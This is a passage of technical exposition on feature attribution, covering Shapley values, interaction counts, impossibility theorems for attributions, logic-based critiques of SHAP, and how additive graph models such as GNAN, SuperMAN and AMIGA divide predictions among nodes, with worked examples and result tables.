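With independent replacement, v for this input is 0.5 when neither feature is fixed, 0 when either one is fixed alone, and 2 when both are. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of 0 − 0.5 and 2 − 0, which is 0.75. For a general input, each feature's value is (x₁x₂ − 0.5)/2. Among rows with the same x₁, the average of x₂ is x₁/2, so the averaged curve for x₁ is (x₁² − 1)/4. At x₁ = 2 this curve gives 0.75, the same as the Shapley value for this input, but the corresponding curve for x₂ gives 0 at x₂ = 1 instead of 0.75.

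The gradient version multiplies slope by value, which gives x₁x₂ for each feature. Among rows with the same x₁, this product averages x₁²/2. The best additive fit, which is the target of distillation, is 0.4(x² − 1) for each feature.

| Explanation | Base value | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values for this input | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 |
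| Averaged Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Averaged gradient × value | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Distilled additive model | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.7 |

If the features were independent, partial dependence, averaged Shapley values and the best additive fit would all give the same curve, because a centred interaction averages to zero over the other features. Tan and colleagues compared the three on a neural network trained on a synthetic function with independent features. The curves had similar shapes, with small differences that probably come from estimation. One of the function's interactions, the product x₁x₂ with both features spread evenly around zero, left no visible trace on any curve. Tan and colleagues conclude that all the allocations are valid and that nothing in the data can show which is better.

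Only the Shapley values computed for the individual input reach the right sum in the table, because the method recomputes them for each input. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, shows the size of this effect on real data. One of its neural networks predicted a risk score for loans with a typical error of 1.91. Shapley values computed separately for each loan predicted the score almost as well, with an error of 1.99. When the values were averaged into one curve per feature, the error rose to 5.10, while a distilled additive model reached about 2.34. The case-by-case totals matched the network so closely because a feature's total could change with the values of the other features. An explanation can therefore be complete for every loan even when the network is far from additive.

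### How common are interactions?

Gosiewska and Biecek tried to count these interactions. Their method, iBreakDown, extends Break Down by letting a pair of features enter together when their interaction is large. They took 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes from the public collection OpenML. On each, they trained a random forest and three gradient-boosted models, which add up many small decision trees. The trees in the boosted models had a maximum depth of one, two or three questions. They explained 50 cases for each model and dataset, which gave 5,600 explanations.

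They report that about 71 percent of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to 2,036 explanations, or 36 percent.

| Model | Explanations with an interaction, out of 1,400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 715 | 51% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 | 46% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 205 | 15% |

The last row should be zero, because a tree of depth one splits on a single feature and a sum of such trees is additive. Four of the 28 datasets account for 192 of the 205 false detections, and in three of those four the method flagged every case. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data. The output scale may be another cause. Boosted classifiers usually add up log-odds. If the benchmark explained probabilities, as the Titanic example does, interactions would appear even for additive trees.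 Some of the detections in the other rows presumably have the same causes.

The count also misses some interactions. iBreakDown ranks single features and pairs by the size of their effects and works down the list, adding a pair only if neither member has already entered. So an interaction usually counts only if it is larger than either feature's own effect. The interaction of −8 between fever and cough would qualify, but one of −4 would not, even though it would still put each symptom's total 2 points away from the effect of removing that symptom.

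Oh gives a more recent estimate from six types of model on six datasets. For each feature, Oh compares its effect when added alone to the baseline with its effect in the full input, and calls the difference its interaction effect. Interaction made up 42 to 79 percent of the explained effect, depending on the model and dataset. This is probably too high, because positive and negative standalone effects can cancel when they are averaged over the background rows, while interaction effects cannot because the calculation takes their absolute values before averaging. The estimate also uses only 10 cases for each combination of model and dataset.

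The share of features and cases with active interactions varied widely between datasets, but little between types of model on the same dataset. It was 78 to 90 percent in models of Californian house prices, where location features act jointly. It was 7 to 17 percent in data on incomes and on house prices in Ames, Iowa, which have many yes-or-no columns.

Some models have hardly any interactions. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) presents a small neural network that predicts how much sunlight snow reflects. The paper measures interactions with Friedman's H-statistic, whose square is roughly the share of variance due to a pair's interaction. The largest value for any pair was 0.18, which corresponds to about 3 percent of the variance. This value is an average over all inputs and covers only pairs. The H-statistic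 was also poor at identifying the pairs that really interacted in Oh's tests on neural networks. Interactions can also depend on the choice of model. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) found complex interactions between a large share of feature pairs in one dataset, but most of them disappeared with more restricted models.

Oh also tested how well a feature's total predicts the way it acts. Using random forests on four datasets, Oh labelled each feature in each case by whether the other features left its effect unchanged, amplified it, made it redundant, blocked it or reversed it. After discarding uncertain labels and features with no real effect, Oh compared pairs of features whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10 percent. Between 45 and 57 percent of these pairs had different labels. A classifier given only the SHAP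 value predicted the label correctly 37 percent of the time, worse than the 47 percent from always choosing the most common label. In a model of wine quality, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 for one wine and 0.175 for another, but its interaction effects were 0.008 and 0.078.

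## Could a better additive method avoid the problem?

Another additive method might give the two wines different explanations, but it would then have to give the same explanation to other cases that differ, because an additive explanation has far fewer numbers than the removal game has outputs.

### More outputs than totals

With three features, the removal game has eight outputs, but an additive explanation has only four numbers: the base value and three totals. It lacks the pure interactions of the three pairs and of the triple. With n features, it lacks 2ⁿ − n − 1 quantities. A method could in principle encode extra information in the later decimal places of a total, but nobody could recover it by adding totals.

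Since an exact match is usually impossible, one can ask for the closest one. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP already provides it, in a particular sense. Among all additive explanations g, the one with Shapley totals minimises

Σ w(S) [ v(S) − g(S) ]², summing over all S

with the weights

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the right base value and completeness. Game theorists had known since 1988 that the Shapley value solves a problem of this kind, as Faigle and Grabisch (2016) recount in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*.

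The weights are largest for sets that are almost empty or almost full. In the arthritis model, a row with one test missing counts about 20 million times as much as a row with 14 tests present. But a row with only one test present counts as much as a row with one missing, so the fit is a compromise between the effect of adding a test on its own and the effect of removing it from the full input.

Other weights give other methods. LIME chooses its weights by rule of thumb. Equal weights on every subset, without the requirement of completeness, give the Banzhaf value. In the game of fever and cough, three choices of weights lead to these fits:

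| Symptoms present | Model | SHAP's weights | Equal weights | No weight on "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| fever only | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| cough only | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| *Total for each symptom* | | *1* | *1* | *−3* |

The last column is exactly right about the effect of removing either symptom, but it gives a healthy person a score of 8. The absolute errors add up to 8 in every column. No additive explanation can have a smaller total here, because the pure interaction is −8 in the model and zero in any additive explanation. The weights only change how the error is distributed across the rows.

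A method is linear if its totals for a sum of games equal the sums of its totals for the individual games. Faigle and Grabisch prove that every linear method solves some least-squares problem, but the fit may be to a transformed version of the game, which makes the result weaker than it sounds. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) proves that, under SHAP's weights, adding terms for pairs and triples of features to the fit leaves each single feature's total equal to its Shapley value.

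One could also drop some of the usual requirements. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* argues that these requirements leave little choice of method. If a method is complete and linear and gives zero to features the model ignores, each feature's total equals the model's slope for that feature times the feature's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the totals also change smoothly as the model changes, the remainder has a bound proportional to the model's greatest curvature. All such methods therefore agree on a linear model, which has no curvature. Because of these limits, the paper keeps only linearity. In its simplest version, a feature's number is its partial dependence, which missed the product x₁x₂ altogether in the earlier comparison.

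### Equal totals, opposite slopes

Totals have to lose information. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the lost information can include the answers to some common questions.

Their theorems cover methods that satisfy completeness, in the sense used so far, and a version of linearity. This linearity requires that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the total the method would give its function alone. SHAP with independent replacement has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's slope along it.

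The problem arises even with one feature. The models t and 3t − 2t² both output 0 at the baseline t = 0 and 1 at the input t = 1, so any method that satisfies completeness gives t a total of 1 in both. But the slope at t = 1 is +1 in the first model and −1 in the second, so raising t to 1.1 increases the first output to 1.1 and reduces the second to 0.88.

The totals do not predict how the outputs respond to a modest change in the input. They do meet the removal standard, because setting t to 0 lowers both outputs by exactly 1. Interaction does not cause the failure, since t has nothing to interact with.

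The general proof works the same way. It starts with any behaviour near the input and any total φ, then bends the curve outside that neighbourhood until its average over the baseline is φ less than the output at the input. Completeness and linearity then force the total to be φ, whatever the curve does nearby. The proof requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood and a "moderately rich" class of models, meaning one that can match the chosen behaviour near the input and continue it outside with two linear pieces. Neural networks of ordinary size can do this, but linear models can't, and for them the total does determine the slope.

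Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a hypothesis test. A user wants to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases, and sees only the totals. Any decision rule answers "falls" with some probability r that depends only on those totals. A model whose output rises and one whose output falls can have the same totals, so r is the same for both. The rule is then right about the falling model with probability r and about the rising one with probability 1 − r. The worst-case success rates for the two kinds of model therefore add up to at most 1, a sum that tossing a coin would also achieve.

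The same argument applies to two practical tasks:

- In recourse, a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome, such as a loan.
- In the search for spurious features, an auditor wants to know whether the output reacts at all to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

Bilodeau and colleagues also point to a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it needs features with more than a few possible values and an eligibility rule is either in force or not. The inference is still unsafe, because gender decided the outcome in the admissions model even though its total was zero.

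These worst-case results don't show how often a rule fails, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that failures are limited to a few odd models. First, they study the simple models axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, and show that for suitable baselines the total at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope 25 to 50 percent of the time. Second, they trained ten small neural networks on each of eight datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, and checked whether the totals predicted the response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

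The poor results on recourse are probably due in part to the experiment's rule for reading the totals, which was that a larger total means increasing the feature would raise the output. In a linear model with weight w, the total is w times the feature's distance from the baseline, so its sign is wrong whenever the feature is below the baseline. If the baseline is the average, that happens in about half of all cases, even though the totals are exact. It never happens when the baseline is the feature's minimum, and Integrated Gradients did generally do better with that baseline. The theorem doesn't depend on this, since it covers every way of reading the totals.

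*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no full ranking of features can be both faithful and stable when features are collinear. As with the near-duplicate blood markers, equally good models can differ in which of two collinear features matters more. A better way of computing totals for one model can't remove that difference between models.

### Large totals for irrelevant features

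In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a different criticism, based on logic. They look for minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction, meaning that if those features keep their values, the predicted class stays the same whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets and irrelevant if it belongs to none. Ideally, irrelevant features would get totals of zero.

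An irrelevant feature can still get the largest Shapley total. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), the pair's next paper, includes an example equivalent to an alarm that sounds if it has power and exactly one of three doors is open. Suppose the power is on and all three doors are shut, so the alarm is silent. The three shut doors guarantee the silence, and no smaller set of facts does, so the power is irrelevant. Yet when v(S) is the average output over all inputs that match the current one on S, each door gets a total of −0.12 and the power gets 0.17, the largest of the four.

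The power's total comes from other rows of the game, where some of the doors are unknown and learning that the power is on doubles the chance that the alarm is sounding. This is also a failure of removal faithfulness. Removing the power from the full input has no effect, because all three doors are known to be shut, while removing any one door raises the average output from 0 to 0.5.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions like this exist for any number of features from four up. They also construct cases where a relevant feature gets a total of zero. They prove that this happens in at least 14 of the roughly 4.3 billion functions of five yes-or-no features, but they call their bounds loose, and the true number may be far higher.

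*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the examples beyond yes-or-no outputs to regression models, including ones whose output can't change abruptly. A small regression tree in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), has the same problem with only two features. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on x₂. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone determines the output, yet its total is 0, while the total for x₂ is 0.25.

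### Changing the game

The critics now blame the removal game. Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the average output with a v(S) that is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. They prove that a feature's total in this game is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses the same game.

For the alarm, the choice of game changes the totals as follows:

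| Removal game | Each door | Power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all inputs | −0.12 | 0.17 | −0.19 |
| Baseline with all doors open and no power | −0.08 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Baseline with only the first door open and power on | −1 for the first, 0 for the others | 0 | −1 |
| Is the silence guaranteed? | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is consistent with *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), which reports that single baselines looked even worse than averages in initial experiments. But the third row also uses a single baseline, and its totals are exact. They explain only why the alarm is silent now when it would sound with the first door open.

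The game in the last row solves the problem it was designed for, but its totals divide up a guarantee, so they no longer add up to the gap between the prediction and an average output. A doctor can't use them to work out how far a risk score would move. They can also be harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for some classifiers that have fast exact algorithms for ordinary Shapley values. The counting argument also applies to this game, as it does to any other. Removing one door lowers the guarantee from 1 to 0, but each door's total is ⅓.

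Létoffé and colleagues also offer a repair that takes less computation. It runs the ordinary SHAP software on a model that outputs 1 when the predicted class stays the same and 0 when it changes. On six small decision trees, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the repaired version did so in none. The repair would not help with the alarm, because the alarm already has only two outputs. The repair would only reverse the signs of the SHAP values, and the power would still rank first.

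Relevance is one possible standard, and it sometimes disagrees with removal. In another of Huang and Marques-Silva's functions, a switch selects which of two inputs to output, and both inputs are 1. The switch is relevant because it and the selected input together guarantee an output of 1. Its total is 0, which they count as an error. But removing only the switch doesn't change the output, so 0 is correct by the removal standard.

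### Asking the model

If someone can say exactly what they want to know, they can often skip the totals and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this for spurious features. Their test tries random values of the suspect feature and reports a dependence if the output moves. It never raises a false alarm, and if the model's output can't change too abruptly, n trials detect a real dependence with probability

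1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the range of values to try, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With L = 1, δ = 5 percent and ε = 1 percent, five trials give a 92 percent chance of detection.

The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark under the same conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Questions about removing one or two features need far fewer. For a patient in the arthritis study, finding the exact effect of removing each blood test takes 29 more rows of the removal game, and finding the effects of removing every pair takes another 406.

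## When can a prediction be divided among the nodes of a graph?

Running the model again for every part of a graph takes a lot of compute when the graph has hundreds of nodes. Several research groups have instead built graph models that are additive by construction, so the contribution totals are computed along with the prediction. But nodes pass information to one another, so it isn't always obvious which node a term in the sum belongs to.

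### Graph Neural Additive Networks

Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, extended GAMs to graphs. Their model, GNAN, learns one function for each feature and one more for distance. It makes a prediction about a whole graph in four steps:

1. Apply the function fₖ to feature k of every node. Adding the results for node j gives that node's own score, Fⱼ.
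2. For every pair of nodes, compute a weight wᵢⱼ, which determines how much node i receives from node j. The weight is ρ(1/(1 + d)) divided by the number of nodes at distance d from i. Here d is the number of edges on the shortest path from j to i, and ρ is the learned distance function.
3. For each node i, add up what it receives from all nodes, including itself: hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼFⱼ, summing over j.
4. Add up hᵢ over all nodes. In a classifier, this sum is the logit.

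The division in step 2 prevents a large crowd of distant nodes from outweighing a few close ones. GNAN actually keeps the features separate until the last step, but the result is the same:

logit = Σ wᵢⱼFⱼ, summing over all pairs of nodes i and j

In one example, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use GNAN to predict whether a molecule causes mutations. The nodes are atoms and the features record only the type of atom, so one figure with a distance curve and a value for each atom type shows the whole model. Calcium, sodium and lithium push the prediction towards "mutagenic", nitrogen and phosphorus push it slightly the other way, and an atom's influence fades with distance. They also compared GNAN with six other graph networks on 13 tasks, and it came first or second on nine.

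They also tried a more flexible readout, which applies a further function to each feature's sum over the nodes. It did not improve the results, and they note that it makes the model harder to interpret. With this readout, the prediction could also no longer be divided among the nodes, because a nonlinear function of a sum makes the nodes' contributions interact.

### Sorting graphs into subsets

A patient's medical record is more naturally represented as a set of graphs than as a single graph. SuperMAN, the model that predicts Crohn's disease, builds one graph for each kind of test, with a node for each result. *Graph Mixing Additive Networks*, a shorter paper by Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues (2025), calls the same model GMAN and reports that it predicts deaths in hospital better than nine rival models.

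The user first sorts the graphs into subsets. SuperMAN then processes each graph with an extended GNAN, which differs from the original in two main ways: a single function can take several features of a node together, and the distance between two results is the time between them. SuperMAN then adds up the node representations to get one vector for the graph.

If a graph is alone in its subset, its vector goes directly into the final sum. If a subset contains several graphs, SuperMAN passes each graph's vector through a neural network, adds up the results and passes that sum through a second network. The output is the sum of the entries of all the subsets' vectors, so the model is additive across subsets and can be non-linear within them.

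Bechler-Speicher and colleagues define totals at three levels:

- TotalContribution(j) = Σ ρ(Δ(w, j)) · Ψ(x_w), summing over all nodes w in the same graph as node j. Here Δ(w, j) is the time between the two results, and Ψ(x_w) is the sum of the feature functions' outputs for node w.
- TotalContribution(G) is the sum of the totals of the nodes in graph G.
- TotalContribution(S) is the sum of the entries in the vector for subset S.

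The first two are valid only if the graph is in a subset of size one. To see why, take a subset of two graphs with values h₁ = h₂ = 1 and output max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). SuperMAN can learn this function, since the first network can leave the values unchanged and the second needs only one standard unit.

| Graphs present | h₁ + h₂ | Output of the subset |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| either one | 1 | 0 |
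| both | 2 | 1 |

The graph formula gives each graph a total of 1. These totals are not even complete, because they add up to 2 and the subset contributes only 1. Shapley values of ½ each would be complete but, as in the AND model, each would be only half the effect of removing its graph. The subset's total of 1 is the effect of removing both graphs at once.

Mixing features within a node is less harmful. It makes separate totals for those features impossible, but they all belong to the same node.

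### What mixing gains

Some patterns require mixing. Suppose a patient is at risk if exactly one of two markers is raised, and let each x be 1 for a raised marker and 0 otherwise. Without mixing, the output is φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂), which has to be above some threshold for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and below it for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first two outputs would then add up to more than twice the threshold, and the other two to less. This is impossible because both sums equal φ₁(0) + φ₁(1) + φ₂(0) + φ₂(1). A mixed subset can compute s(2 − s) with s = x₁ + x₂, which gives 1 when exactly one marker is raised and 0 otherwise. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use examples like this to prove that mixing lets the model represent more functions.

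SuperMAN scored 97.41 at predicting whether intensive-care patients would stay longer than 72 hours, and 83.93 at predicting Crohn's disease. These scores are AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 100 is perfect. The best of eight rival models scored 97.00 and 83.36. The first task leaves little room for improvement because about 93 percent of the patients stayed that long, so random guessing would score about 93. In the Crohn's data, half the people developed the disease, so random guessing would score about 50.

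A comparison of different groupings of the 17 tests in the Crohn's data gives a better idea of what mixing adds:

| Grouping of the tests | AUPRC | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 79.66 | 0.96 |
| By biological function | 83.93 | 0.27 |
| Mostly pairs | 81.50 | 1.3 |
| By standard diagnostic panel | 79.06 | 3.4 |
| Derived from the data | 79.04 | 7.8 |
| Broad categories | 75.21 | 2.3 |

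The best grouping gained 4.3 points over no grouping. Two others made little difference on average, and the broad categories did worse than no grouping, so a model that can represent more functions does not necessarily predict better for new patients.

The best grouping also leaves 14 of the 17 tests without valid node totals, because only platelets, haemoglobin and iron have subsets to themselves. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues illustrate node totals for Crohn's disease with a person whose main contributors include lymphocytes and faecal calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation. The best model mixes both with other tests. Their node totals can be valid only in a model that keeps them separate, such as the ungrouped one, which scored 79.66. A smaller share of node totals was lost for intensive care, where the chosen model mixed seven respiratory signals and kept the other 29 separate.

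To see which components mattered, they removed or replaced parts of the best Crohn's model and retrained it. The AUPRC fell by:

- 20 percent when a plain average replaced the learned mixing;
- 15 percent when an ordinary neural network for each node replaced the extended GNAN;
- 12 percent when the model ignored the time between results;
- 4 percent when each feature had its own function, as in the original GNAN.

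The first figure probably overstates the value of non-linear mixing. All graphs in a subset share the same feature and distance functions, so a model that averages them has to treat six kinds of white-cell count alike. The ungrouped model doesn't mix either, but it has separate functions for each test and came much closer to the best score.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also examined the subset totals by adding increasing amounts of noise to the features in one subset, along the direction in which those features vary most, and recording how the prediction changed. When each lab test had its own subset, calprotectin and platelets raised the predicted risk and lymphocytes lowered it. With the best grouping, the subset of inflammation markers had the largest effect.

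A separate model was trained for each grouping, so the two sets of curves describe different models. The calprotectin curve from the ungrouped model therefore can't show how much calprotectin contributes to the inflammation subset's total in the grouped model.

They describe the noise test as a quantitative measure of faithfulness, but it could hardly have failed. The model adds up its subsets' totals, so changing the features in one subset must change the sum by exactly as much as that subset's total changes. This would be true even of an untrained model. The curves show how sensitive the prediction is to each subset, but a subset with a large total can have a flat curve.

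### Receiving nodes and source nodes

In *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions* (October 2026), Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues argue that a GNAN node total includes the features of other nodes, an objection that applies even without mixing. In their example of two neighbouring nodes, u's features are worth 1 and v's are worth 0. Each node gives its own features a weight of 1 and its neighbour's features a weight of 0.5.

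| | From u's features | From v's features | Total by receiving node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received by u | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Received by v | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Total by source node** | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Adding across the rows credits the node that receives each amount, so v gets 0.5 even though its own features contribute nothing. Adding down the columns credits the node whose features supplied each amount, so u gets 1.5 and v gets 0. Both pairs of totals are complete, but only the column totals predict the effect of removing a node's features. Setting u's features to a value that contributes 0 lowers the output by 1.5, and doing the same to v changes nothing.

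This holds for any GNAN. If a baseline replaces the features of node j and changes its score from Fⱼ to Fⱼ⁰, the logit falls by

(Fⱼ − Fⱼ⁰) · Σ wᵢⱼ, summing over all receiving nodes i

whatever the features of the other nodes are. As long as the graph itself stays the same, GNAN has no interactions between nodes, and source totals measured from the right baseline are exact. The baseline matters here too. In the mutation model, an atom with every feature set to zero still has a score of −5.67, so its source total is the effect of removing its features only after one subtracts that score times the atom's weights.

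Published formulas differ on which node gets the credit. SuperMAN's TotalContribution(j) credits the receiving node, so it gave totals of 4 and 4 to the two nodes with learned values of 3 and 1. Totals by source node would be 6 and 2, which are the effects of removing each node's features. The GNAN paper by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues notes that a node's representation is a "mediator" for the influence of other nodes. Its printed formula fixes the source node and sums over receiving nodes, although the accompanying text assigns the result to the receiving node. The objection to crediting the receiving node therefore fits SuperMAN's formula better than GNAN's. In either model, anyone can correct the totals without retraining by adding up the columns.

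The same correction isn't possible in G-NAMRFF, a variant of GNAN. Reddy, Saketh and Chandran (2025) introduced it in *Interpretable and Parameter Efficient Graph Neural Additive Models with Random Fourier Features* because they thought GNAN neglected local neighbourhoods. According to Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, G-NAMRFF combines the features of neighbouring nodes before applying its curved functions. As with the mixed pair of graphs, the output therefore doesn't split into separate amounts for each source.

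### Deleting a node

Removing a node's features leaves the node in the graph, where it still receives information and connects other nodes. Deleting the node removes its row from the table as well as its column. Deleting v from the two-node graph lowers the output from 1.5 to 1, because v no longer receives 0.5 from u. Deleting u lowers the output by 1.5. These effects add up to 2, more than the whole output, so no complete pair of totals can match both.

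Deleting a node can also change the distances between the remaining nodes. Consider a chain of three nodes whose ends are worth 1 each and whose middle is worth 0. Let ρ be 1 for a node itself, 0.5 at distance one, 0.25 at distance two and 0 if there is no path.

| Receiving node | From the left end | From the middle | From the right end | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
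| Middle | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Right end | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |

The middle node has two neighbours at distance one, so each gets half of the 0.5. The middle node's total is 0 by source and 0.5 by receiver, but deleting it lowers the output from 3 to 2. That loss consists of the 0.5 the middle node received and the 0.5 the two ends received from each other along the path through it.

*Ex-GraphRAG* (Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that answers biomedical questions. The system retrieves part of a large graph of medical facts, encodes it with a variant of GNAN, and passes the result and a text version of the same facts to a language model. The nodes with the largest source totals had few direct links to one another and were connected through nodes with small totals, such as classes of drugs.

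The researchers then kept in the text only the 25 nodes with the largest totals. For questions where the system had searched up to three steps from its starting points, the share with a correct first answer fell from 0.293 to 0.212, a drop of 28 percent. With a one-step search, it fell from 0.285 to 0.257. Kor Sade and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of connecting nodes. But they discarded every node outside the top 25, whether or not it connected others, and did not compare this with discarding nodes at random. The totals are exact only for the encoder's output, which passes through another neural network before it reaches the language model, so a node with a small total could still matter a lot to the answer.

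### AMIGA's three channels

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues also criticise GNAN for describing a graph only by the distances between nodes, which can be the same in graphs with different structures. In a triangular prism, every node has three neighbours and two nodes at distance two. The same is true of a graph with two groups of three nodes, where each node is connected only to the three nodes in the other group, but this graph contains no triangles and the prism does. If all nodes have the same features, GNAN gives both graphs the same score.

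Their other criticism is that multiplying a feature function by a distance function tangles their effects together. For example,

(3 + x)(2 + u) = 6 + 2x + 3u + xu

contains a constant, an effect of the feature x, an effect of the distance term u and a joint effect. One could also double the first function and halve the second without changing any prediction, so the height of either curve means little by itself.

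Their own model, AMIGA, describes structure by motifs, which are small patterns of connected nodes such as triangles. It considers 29 patterns of three to five nodes and keeps those that are unusually common in the training graphs, compared with randomly rewired versions in which every node has the same number of edges as before. For each node v, the model has the features x_v and a list c_v of how often v takes part in each motif. Its score for a graph is

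s(G) = β₀ + Σ [ F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v) · B(c_v) ], summing over all nodes v

The three terms are the feature channel, the structural channel and the interaction channel. Each of F, S, A and B is a sum of functions of one variable.

As in a GAM, one could move constants between the channels without changing the predictions. AMIGA prevents this by centring F, S, A and B so that each averages zero over the training data. It averages within each graph first and then across graphs, so that large graphs don't count more than small ones. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues prove that this centring makes the three channels unique. The result is a functional ANOVA with two inputs, the features and the motif counts. The interaction channel can still be divided among particular pairs of features and motifs in more than one way.

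One of their examples is a molecule with three bromine atoms:

| Part of the score | Value |
|---|---|
| Feature channel | −0.70 |
| Structural channel | 0.12 |
| Interaction channel | −2.25 |
| Constant β₀ | 0.67 |
| **Score** | **−2.16** |

Positive scores mean "not mutagenic". The model classifies this molecule as mutagenic, with a probability of about 0.90. Each bromine atom has a total of −0.87, of which −0.64 comes from the interaction between bromine and one motif. The same motif raises the score when it contains fluorine.

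Centring lets us interpret these channels in terms of removal. Suppose we leave the graph unchanged and replace a node's features with random draws from the reference distribution. F and A then average zero, so the expected fall in the score is F(x_v) + A(x_v)B(c_v), the sum of the node's feature and interaction channels, and its structural channel remains. Replacing every atom's type this way would move the average score from −2.16 to 0.67 + 0.12 = 0.79, on the non-mutagenic side.

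Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues compared AMIGA with GNAN and three black-box graph networks on ten tasks. The first four rows below give AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The other rows give the average error, where lower is better.

| Task | GNAN | AMIGA | Best black-box network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.751 | 0.828 | 0.868 |
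| NCI1 | 0.651 | 0.768 | 0.868 |
| PROTEINS | 0.821 | 0.733 | 0.811 |
| PTC-MR | 0.501 | 0.574 | 0.593 |
| BA-Reg 1 (synthetic) | 372.1 | 4.2 | 108.4 |
| BA-Reg 2 (synthetic) | 8.87 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Crippen | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| QM9, polarisability | 2.66 | 3.35 | 0.44 |
| QM9, HOMO energy | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| QM9, dipole moment | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

AMIGA beats GNAN on eight tasks and loses on PROTEINS and polarisability. The best black-box network beats AMIGA on all eight real-world tasks but loses to it on the two synthetic ones, where the answer depends on planted copies of a five-node "house", a pattern that motif counts are well suited to detect.

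Centring may explain the poor result on polarisability. This property tends to grow with the number of atoms, but centring makes the average atom contribute about zero, so AMIGA can't add a fixed amount for each atom.

GNAN's ranking also depends on the experiment. In the original paper, it had the lowest error of any model on all three QM9 tasks, but here it did worse than all three black-box networks on each task.

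AMIGA's node totals identified the nodes in the planted houses almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 and 1.00, compared with 0.71 and 0.45 for GNAN's. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues rightly call this a test of plausibility. GNAN had not learned either synthetic task well, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of GNAN might not highlight the houses.

### "Faithful by construction"

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues call SuperMAN's scores "faithful by construction" because they are the values the model adds up. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues likewise argue that AMIGA's explanations are faithful because they reconstruct the score exactly. Both claims are correct if faithfulness means completeness or additivity by construction, but neither implies removal faithfulness.

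Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that the amounts AMIGA assigns to motifs are not the causal effects of deleting those motifs. AMIGA calculates how much a node's contribution changes when the number of copies of a motif it belongs to goes from zero to the observed number, then divides that change equally among the copies. Suppose a node contributes 0 if it is in no triangles, 0.9 if it is in one and 1 if it is in two. If the node is in two triangles, AMIGA assigns 0.5 to each, but breaking up one of them lowers the node's contribution by only 0.1.

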